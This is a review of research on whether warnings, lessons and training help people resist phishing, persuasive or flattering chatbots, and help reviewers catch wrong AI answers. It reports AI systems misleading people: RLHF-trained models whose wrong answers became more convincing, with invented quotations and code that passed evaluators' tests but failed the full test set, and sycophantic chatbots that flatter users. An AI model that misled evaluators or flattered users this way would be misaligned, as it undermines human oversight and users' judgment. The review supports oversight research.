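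Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues tried to correct for these problems statistically in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026). They had 192,840 records of how 19,341 university employees responded to 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked. The researchers first adjusted for lasting differences between people, using information such as their jobs and whether they had clicked on their first test email. This reduced the gap to 1.4 percentage points. Their preferred method also gave more weight to behaviour that a person's record made unlikely, so that past clicks no longer predicted who got a lesson. With this method, the gap was 7.1 points. They think the true effect plausibly lies between the two figures.

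Everyone who clicked also got a lesson, so these records cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click, and they do not prove that lessons make people click more. The hospital trial can separate the two effects because some people there who clicked saw only an error message. Its trained groups did slightly better. A lesson may help people who clicked and still leave them more likely to click in future than people who had never clicked.

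Hydari and colleagues' most practical finding is that the risk of clicking again varied with the design of the lesson page. After a page with none of the features they studied, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by about 6.2 percentage points. The increase was about 1.3 points if the page dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and it almost disappeared if the page also urged people to report suspicious emails. However, the university did not assign these designs at random. Each page belonged to one campaign, and the pages about emotions and shortcuts only followed emails that appealed to curiosity. People who spent at least 20 seconds on a page were also slightly more likely to click next time than people who left within ten. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no penalty teaches people that clicking is safe, though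 it is also possible that more trusting people read longer.

Other designs have shown promise. In *It's a Match*, Schöni, Roch and colleagues (2025) found that training tailored to the individual brought people with different starting abilities up to a similar level. Hydari and colleagues mention mindfulness training among the methods earlier researchers tried, which would make sense if the main problem is attention. They caution that the effects of such training may fade and may not carry over to new kinds of email.

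### Warnings and collective reporting

In Lain and colleagues' 15-month trial, warnings on emails worked much better than lessons. A third of the employees saw a short notice above each simulated phishing email saying that it looked suspicious, a third saw a longer notice that gave reasons, and a third saw no notice. The group without notices clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for the short-notice group and 1,289 for the long-notice group. Both notices cut clicks by about two-thirds, and giving reasons made no significant difference.

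The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of warnings. In the trial they appeared on every simulated phishing email and no others, so employees could learn that a warning meant a fake. A real filter misses some phishing and puts warnings on some genuine emails, and people pay less attention to warnings that are often wrong. A warning can still help where a lesson cannot, because it appears when the reader is deciding what to do and gives the reader information about that particular email.

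The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told they had been right reported more. About 68 per cent of employees' reports were correct. Software first sorted the reports from more than 21,000 employees, leaving the IT department only about one or two a day to check by hand. In the last five months, the reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns.

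Sending a phishing email to more people makes it more likely that somebody will click, but also that somebody will report it. If 100 people receive the email and each has a 10 per cent chance of clicking and a 10 per cent chance of reporting, both will almost certainly happen, so the report has to come first. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for 9 of 17 simulated emails. The lead was typically about half an hour, which is too short to rely on a person to read the report and block the email. Training did not significantly improve the timing.

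### What carries over to reviewers of AI outputs

The phishing results probably apply best to people who approve an AI agent's actions. A programmer with approval fatigue is much like an employee with a full inbox, since nearly everything either of them sees is harmless and a click takes less than a second. Another lesson on dangerous commands is unlikely to help a programmer who already knows what they look like, but a warning that appears only on risky requests might help.

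Raters and radiologists are paid to scrutinise each output, so they are already paying attention. A reminder therefore helps them less, and their skill matters more. Their employers can also make them finish a course, but the trial at the financial firm suggests that finishing one is not enough.

The frequency of feedback is a more important difference. The hospital tested its employees once a month and gave an explanation only to those who clicked, typically about a tenth of them. An employer could give a reviewer feedback far more often by mixing outputs with known answers into her normal work. None of the phishing trials described here tested that kind of practice, so their poor results are weak evidence about whether it would work.

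The phishing trials also mostly counted clicks on fake emails, so they don't show whether training made people better at telling fake emails from real ones or just more suspicious of all email. Ho and colleagues think a lesson that lasts a few seconds may add little beyond "increased paranoia". An employee who ignores a real email from HR may cause only a small delay, but a reviewer of AI outputs who rejects good answers at random makes the ratings useless.

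AI outputs are also harder to judge than phishing emails. Training courses teach people to look for clues such as spelling mistakes and odd web addresses. Rozema and Davis rated an email as hard if it had few such clues and closely resembled the recipient's ordinary work. People clicked on 15 per cent of the hard emails and 7 per cent of the easy ones. In Tóth and colleagues' study, the most successful email imitated a notification from project-management software and addressed the recipient by name. A chatbot's answer normally has no spelling mistakes and addresses the reader's exact question, so nearly every wrong answer would be rated hard by the same standard.

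Phishing emails are also easier for software to catch than many wrong answers are, because the link leads to the wrong website however convincing the text is. A password manager, for example, will not fill in a password on a site it doesn't recognise, and Ho and colleagues expect such tools to be a better investment than training. Software can catch an invented court case in a similar way, but not a subtly wrong argument about how to treat a patient.

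Collective reporting should also work for AI outputs when many people meet the same problem. If a new version of a coding agent starts to describe risky deletions as routine cleaning, the first programmer to notice can alert the agent's developer, who can then warn everyone else or block the action. Reporting offers much less protection against a model that adapts its argument to each reader, because the argument may persuade the only person who sees it.

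## Experiments that warn or teach people before they talk to a persuasive AI

Unlike a phishing email, a chatbot can answer a person's objections and adapt its argument to their views. Researchers have recently begun to test whether a warning or a short lesson helps people resist this kind of influence. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion, some see a warning, and all talk to a chatbot instructed to influence them. Then they state their opinion again.

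Results from 2026 are mixed. A warning made people harder to persuade when the chatbot argued against their political views, but warnings made little or no difference when the chatbot flattered them.

### A warning before a political argument

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was a short paragraph explaining that language models make unintended mistakes, but that somebody can also instruct a model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may then present only one side. People discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5 in the second. The chatbot argued against each person's initial position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle of the scale.

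Across both experiments, people who saw the warning changed their attitudes 48 per cent less than people who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). The effect was clear in the first experiment but borderline in the second. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue, but this made no significant difference.

The 48 per cent figure depends on how the results are combined. Unwarned people moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a scale from 0 to 100. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the effect of the warning in points instead of percentages, it was 2.1 points, about a quarter of 8.4. The averages weight the experiments differently, so neither 48 per cent nor a quarter is definitive.

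Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and here a milder answer counted as movement towards the chatbot. A warning could not prevent that, so both fractions may understate the share of real persuasion that the warning removed.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI in general. Trust fell by an extra 0.8 points out of 100, and the true effect is unlikely to exceed 2.4 points. People seem to have applied the warning to the conversation they were having, which is what an employer would want from a reviewer.

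### Lessons that take a few minutes

Lessons aim to teach people something they can use even without a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game called LLMimic in which the player plays a language model in training. The player first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates sample answers, and finally chooses between two answers to earn a higher reward, as in RLHF. The game also shows how a model can learn to persuade people with emotional appeals and personal details. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

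Each of the 274 participants then met one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels. The players had 42 per cent lower odds than the control group of going along with the chatbot (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.045). If half of the control group had gone along, about 37 per cent of the players would have. The confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the real benefit could be large or close to zero.

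The three-minute lesson *Think First, Verify Always* teaches people to pause before they act on an urgent request and to check important information through a second source. In a trial with 151 people, those who took it scored 65.3 per cent on a test immediately afterwards, while those who took a lesson on passwords, backups and similar topics scored 57.4 per cent.

The results for individual questions show what people learned. One question described an email from the chief executive asking for gift cards. The best response was to check with the chief executive through an official channel, which 80 per cent of the trained group chose, compared with 65 per cent of the others. The lesson had taught almost exactly that response. More usefully, trained people were better at comparing a statement with a picture of its source, which is close to what a reviewer does when checking a citation. For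 example, they more often noticed that a statement about a list of 50 women in AI ethics did not match a source that described a list of 100.

But the lesson had no clear effect when people had to judge statements without a source. Some of the eight statements were true, such as the date of the Hubble telescope's launch, and others were false, such as the discovery of liquid water on Pluto. Trained people judged 62 per cent correctly and untrained people 58 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lesson may have taught people to use evidence they were given, but not to recognise a false statement from its text alone. The test also asked people what they would do, and not all of them would do it at work.

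### Labels on a chatbot that flatters

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study of 2,405 participants led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people up to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or repair a conflict. In one example of sycophancy, someone had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. Most readers of an online forum thought this was wrong, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

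Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warning labels help people resist a sycophantic chatbot. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Three groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second group's added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

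The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two labels about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But people who saw these labels were still about as sure they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no label.

Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) report the same gap between perception and influence across six interventions and 3,982 people. If that total includes people from the label experiment, the two results are not independent, so adding the sample sizes would be unwise.

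The labels reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The more severe label reduced people's belief that they had been right by nearly as much, 0.09, but this was not significant. The confidence interval for the second effect runs from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so the label could have had a small benefit. It is safer to conclude that labels have at most a small effect on flattery's influence than that they have none.

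### Why an opponent may be easier to resist than a flatterer

The chatbot in the political experiments disagreed with most people, so they already had a reason to look for flaws in its case. A warning gave them another reason, and confirmation bias helped the warning work. When a chatbot instead agrees with someone, for example by telling her that she treated her sister fairly, she has to argue against herself to resist, so the same bias makes the warning less effective.

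Flattery also concerns the listener's view of herself, whereas a political argument is usually about something else. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels change what people think of the chatbot, while flattery works through feelings. In their experiment, the labels did not reduce people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them. They also cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere.

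Self-image probably doesn't fully explain this, though. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions. If warnings fail there too, the subject of the conversation matters less than whether the chatbot takes the user's side.

The warnings also differed in whether they mentioned intent. Orchinik and Rand warned people that somebody might have told the model to manipulate them. The flattery labels described a tendency of the chatbot, without suggesting that anybody wanted to mislead, and left people to decide whether it applied to them, and many would decide that it did not. Jurafsky says in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that users know models flatter, but do not realise that this makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful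 AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, and Ye, Kraut and Rathje found that users miss flattery aimed at themselves. A person can know that chatbots flatter people and still take a compliment to herself as a fair assessment, which resembles the bias blind spot.

Even a perfectly rational person may gain only partial protection from a warning that a chatbot might flatter. Suppose she thinks her business idea has a 50 per cent chance of success. An honest chatbot would praise two-thirds of good ideas and one-third of bad ones, so its praise should raise her estimate to 67 per cent. Now she learns that the chatbot is equally likely to be honest or to be a flatterer that praises everything. By Bayes' rule, the praise should still raise her estimate, to

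(½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1) / [(½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1) + (½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1)] = 56 per cent.

If the chatbot is a flatterer, its praise was uninformative and she should have stayed at 50, but if it is honest, she should have gone to 67. She can't tell from the warning which kind of chatbot she has, so the warning reduces her error with a flatterer but introduces an error with an honest chatbot.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and ideally rational users, who could still become confident of something false. According to PPC Land, neither warning the users nor restricting the chatbot to factual statements solved the problem. A simulation cannot show how often this happens to real people, but it suggests that better reasoning alone would not be enough to prevent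 it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same warning and topic and varying only whether the chatbot agrees with the person. Until they do, the contrast between opponents and flatterers is a plausible but uncertain explanation, because the experiments also differed in their chatbots, warnings and measures.

The contrast suggests that employers could change who reviews which AI outputs. A programmer whose coding agent calls her plan excellent is like the people who discussed their own disputes. A colleague who reads the same exchange is not being praised and may notice the flattery more easily. But if the colleague shares the programmer's opinion of the plan, an answer that agrees with it will appeal to the colleague too.

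Teaching people to ask better questions is another option, since a chatbot can only agree with an opinion it can detect. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied a task in which people ranked items with an AI's help. Users' mistakes carried over into the AI's advice, which made both the advice and the users' final work worse. A lesson on AI and prompt writing reduced the direct copying of wrong rankings but did not stop users' errors from spreading. A reviewer could go further by asking for the model's assessment before revealing her own.

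### What happens when the chatbot is right

Resistance to persuasion is only useful if people resist bad arguments more than good ones. Orchinik and Rand's experiments cannot show whether warned people did this, because most of the political topics used have reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future research.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that warning people about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive, which is worrying because it had been instructed to argue truthfully. The 2,144 participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT was instructed to talk them out of it without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, some participants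 read that the model's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

The stronger message made people harder to correct. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, but by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among those who saw the stronger one. The share of people who abandoned the misconception altogether was 34 per cent without a message and 22 per cent with the stronger one.

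People who read the stronger message wrote more and argued back more, and they were not clearly more dismissive. They were using this effort to defend a mistake, though a supervisor watching them might have taken it for good scrutiny.

Another message in the same experiment said only that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as a final authority. It had no detectable effect. This fits the table's suggestion that people respond to a warning when it gives them an opponent.

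| Experiment | What the warning said about the AI | What the chatbot did | Change in its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Somebody may have told it to manipulate | Usually argued against the user | 48% lower |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It may be biased, in no particular direction | Corrected the user | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It leans towards the party the user opposes | Corrected the user | 23% lower, or 28% with the stronger message |
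| Ibrahim and colleagues | It may agree when the user is wrong | Took the user's side | None detected |

A reviewer who becomes more resistant to right and wrong answers alike can get worse at her job. Suppose a chatbot argues for 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and an unwarned reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. She judges 70 of the 100 correctly. Now suppose a warning halves both acceptance rates, to 40 and 20 per cent. She rejects 40 wrong answers instead of 30, but accepts only 20 right ones instead of 40, so her total falls to 60. Her d′, a measure of how well she separates right from wrong, drops from about 1.1 to 0.6.

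In all three scenarios of the LLMimic trial, players were less likely than the control group to do what the chatbot wanted. This looks like general wariness, because one scenario involved a genuine charity. Among people who paid, however, players gave more on average than the control group to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). Fan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that players distinguished between the two requests. The evidence is weak because it excludes everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused.

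General wariness would do harm if AI advice is usually helpful, even when it flatters. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings. The AI was measurably sycophantic and offered more considerations for the side people already favoured. On average, its advice still moved them away from their first leaning, because the information in it outweighed the flattery. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this benefit. Someone who ignored the AI because of a label would have lost that information along with the flattery.

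### The dispute over inoculation games

Researchers who study inoculation (a warning plus a weak example of the trick) have disagreed about a central question, whether its protection is selective. The best-known form of inoculation is *Bad News*, a game in which players pose as producers of fake news and win followers with tricks such as impersonating experts and stirring up anger. A similar game, *Go Viral!*, covers COVID-19 misinformation. Early studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing, and many researchers took this as evidence that the games worked.

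*Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of those studies with methods from signal detection theory. When the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more inclined to call everything false, but no better at telling true from fake.

Defenders of inoculation have replied in two ways, one of which was to improve the games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, added short exercises in which players judged items and learned whether their answers were right, which improved discrimination. The result supports part of the criticism, since the game needed the addition. It is also consistent with the debiasing trials in which practice with feedback worked better than videos.

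The other reply, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon and colleagues, 2025), pooled 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. On average, inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. The team included Sander van der Linden, who helped create *Bad News*, but the analysis used the kind of measure the critics had asked for.

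The two findings are compatible, because an average over many kinds of inoculation can be positive even if two particular games, played without feedback, only make people more suspicious. The results also depend on the test items. If the true items are bland and the fake ones are sensational, someone who has learned to distrust sensational language will seem good at telling them apart, but will do worse on an exciting true story or a dull false one. A chatbot's wrong answers usually sound as sober as its right ones, so lessons about sensational language would do little to help a reviewer.

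Inoculation can also teach the facts of a subject instead of general tricks. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of preparing 65 people to defend true claims about health. Depending on the topic, each person read about the claim, wrote a rebuttal of a weak counterargument, practised debating with a chatbot, or did nothing. They then read a well-written article that misused citations to attack the claim. After adjusting for how easily each person was swayed, the researchers found that practice with the chatbot produced more resistance than reading or writing.

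This method requires somebody to know in advance which claims are true and which ones an attacker will dispute. A hospital could use it to prepare staff for common false claims about vaccines, but not for every answer a medical chatbot might give. Every article in the experiment also attacked a true claim, so participants could have succeeded just by being more stubborn.

### How protection fades and what boosters can do

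None of the trials of warnings and lessons against persuasive chatbots shows how long the protection lasts. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes right after the conversation, the three-minute lesson ended with a test, and players of LLMimic met their chatbot in the same session. Szabó and colleagues also left no gap between the preparation and the attack. They note that resistance is typically stronger after a delay, perhaps because people need time to think of counterarguments. Over weeks, however, forgetting weakens resistance.

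Longer studies exist for inoculation against fake news. Maertens and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, followed people who had played *Bad News*. When the researchers tested them regularly, the effect lasted at least three months. Without regular tests, it was no longer significant after two months. The tests seem to have worked as practice, although the researchers hadn't designed them for that purpose.

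*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. Booster sessions that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped restore the effect. Forgetting therefore explains much of the decline, and employers can reduce it with booster sessions.

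The banner with the flattery label stayed on screen during the whole conversation, so forgetting cannot explain why the labels failed, and a booster would only remind people of something they could already see. Boosters are worth considering where a lesson works at first, as some inoculation does. They need not be separate sessions. Regular tests maintained the effect of *Bad News*, and putting outputs with known answers in a reviewer's queue could serve the same purpose.

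Booster sessions eventually take more time than the original lesson. Ten minutes a month for 500 reviewers adds up to 1,000 hours a year. But a monthly session also lets the employer replace old examples with tricks that reviewers have missed since the last one. If the persuader is adapting too, these updates matter more than refreshing reviewers' memories.

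## Experiments with people judging AI answers

Experiments on persuasive chatbots mostly measure changes of opinion, so it is often unclear whether people resisted bad arguments or good ones. When a question has a settled answer, researchers can count how often people approve a wrong answer. Several experiments have done this with people whose preparation ranged from a few practice examples to a 20-hour course, and they still approved many wrong answers. But few of these experiments had an untrained group for comparison, so they mainly show which errors remain after preparation, not how many it prevented.

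### Answers trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. The study used two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

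For the stories, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide whether the model had picked the right one of two answers. They could see the story and the model's argument. For the programs, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per verdict and could write tests and run the code. All evaluators practised on warm-up examples first and earned more for correct verdicts.

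The researchers tried two reward models for the stories. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and the other imitated users of ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
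|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar judgements | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward from ChatbotArena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, though the paper's summary gives these figures as per cent. In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60 per cent more of the wrong outputs in both cases. The models' outputs were hardly more correct than before.

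A mistake rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than tossing a coin. The rise in mistakes suggests that evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more lenient. With the ChatbotArena reward, the model was right about half of the time both before and after RLHF. If evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have rejected fewer right answers and approved more wrong ones, and their total mistakes would probably have changed little.

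With both kinds of reward, raters came to approve more than 50 per cent of wrong story answers. Above that rate, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. Under the first reward, approval rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. If all wrong answers were equally persuasive and raters judged independently, a majority of 11 raters would have approved a wrong answer 27 per cent of the time at the starting rate and 85 per cent of the time at the final rate.

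The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

Before RLHF, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 per cent for the earlier program, but the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the earlier one.

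A course could teach reviewers to check for these weaknesses, for example by searching the story for every quotation or testing programs with very large or unusual inputs. But evaluators had only three minutes, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Training can't make up for that lack of time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or time, so their experiment cannot show how much more of either would have helped.

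### A dispute about how the model was trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training probably produced much of the effect. The program that trained the story model cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. This training gives a model little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

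They then gave the full stories to both the reward model and a newer language model. With the ChatbotArena reward, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, so the model actually improved at the task. When the researchers shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. The pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the shortened stories were not the only cause of the original result.

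Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. For the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and they suspect that a tight limit on output length encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain the model for that task.

A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that a reward model without access to the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They object that the experiment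 probably exaggerates the effect for ordinary RLHF.

The critique seriously weakens the study as an estimate of what RLHF normally does, but it weakens the evidence about human evaluators less. The evaluators saw wrong answers that were more persuasive and approved more of them, whatever caused the model to write them. The faulty setup also resembles the hardest case for scalable oversight, where the model cannot find the right answer and the evaluators cannot check it.

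### Teaching people to cross-examine a model

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while talking to a chatbot. People with the chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. The researchers suggested that people succeeded partly by questioning the chatbot skilfully. If so, a course could teach reviewers these questioning techniques.

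Recchia and colleagues taught those techniques to 192 people recruited online. A tutorial, which typically took 18 minutes, explained that the chatbot was usually right but sometimes made things up. It suggested asking about specific facts before asking for an answer, and asking a separate true-or-false question about each possible answer. It also explained that the chatbot tended not to contradict itself within a conversation, so people should restart the conversation and see whether its claims stayed the same. Participants took short quizzes to check that they had understood.

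Each person then answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers chose questions so that the model, asked directly, was right on three of the four. People were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting its direct answer every time.

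The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often people corrected the model's mistakes and how often they introduced new ones. The model's direct answer was wrong for 192 of the 768 verdicts. People reached the right answer in 72 of those cases, a hit rate of 38 per cent. But they failed to choose the right answer in about 103 of the 576 cases where the model had been right, a false alarm rate of about 18 per cent. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6. People could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

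Questioning did expose some errors. In 40 of the 72 rescued cases, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so people had no error left to catch. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

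All participants learned the techniques, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without the training. It shows only that 18 minutes of instruction did not bring them up to the model's level. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the other half on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

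The researchers also told half of the participants about a £6 bonus. A participant would earn it if an AI that imitated her questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on other questions. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference, and nobody earned it, although one person came close with a method that raised the AI's accuracy from 75 to 84.9 per cent. This is a weak test of motivation, because the bonus was small and did not depend on whether the participant's own answers were right. A few short tests of numeracy and logic predicted success weakly or not at all, so they would be of little use for choosing reviewers.

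### What people already knew

To find out why Bowman and colleagues had obtained better results, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier conversations. People who answered general-knowledge questions correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

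This suggests that many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. People using this strategy can score higher than they or the chatbot would alone, even if they have no skill in judging answers. For example, a person who knows the answers to 40 per cent of four-option questions and guesses the rest would score 55 per cent on her own. If the chatbot is right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not she knows the answer, she would score 76 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) by answering what she knows and deferring on everything else. But if the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, including on everything she knows, the same strategy would give her 90 per cent, which is no better than the chatbot alone.

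People talk longer about questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong, so the message counts do not prove that questioning the chatbot was useless or harmful. On questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Prior knowledge could not help with those questions, so it does not explain why the pairs did well on them.

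### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

The people in the first experiment could not look anything up, so for their main experiment Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers and asked each of them to research 48 questions online over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes on each question. Participants first saw an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and knew that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". As before, 75 per cent of the answers were right. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions written by the same model.

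Participants who received the list scored 73 per cent and the others 74 per cent, no better than the model. After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One explained that the AI had to be right because nothing they found had "specifically disputed" its answer.

Becoming more confident after an unsuccessful search can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer is 75 per cent likely to be right, and that her research would expose 30 per cent of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81 per cent. But her average confidence across all wrong answers should fall to about 57 per cent, because it drops to zero for the three in ten she exposes. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose. People must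 have missed contrary evidence, given too much weight to finding none, or found misleading sources. The model answered only 12 of the questions wrongly, so a few unusually misleading topics could have strongly affected the result.

The last 39 participants to join could earn $15 for each correct answer, but they still became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing research. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

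A lesson could teach reviewers to ask what evidence would prove an answer wrong and how likely they would be to find it. That might reduce overconfidence, but it would not give them the legal or medical knowledge that the questions required. Experts thought that only 39 per cent of the AI's suggestions for research would help a non-expert find the right answer.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Their scores varied much more, from 50 to 90 per cent, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group was small and not randomly assigned. Still, someone whose true level is 73 per cent would be unlikely to score 90 per cent on 48 questions by luck. Seeing the model's answers seems to have pulled both strong and weak participants towards the model's score. An employer who wants independent checks might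 therefore get more from a few proven researchers who have not seen the AI's answer than from a larger group who have.

Recchia and colleagues point out that they tested only simple methods, on two-option questions, with judges who mostly lacked expertise. Full debates or expert judges might do better.

### Physicians after a 20-hour course

Physicians have the expertise that those judges lacked. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

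Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half of the physicians access to its real recommendations and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then scored the answers, including the possible diagnoses chosen, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps.

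| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

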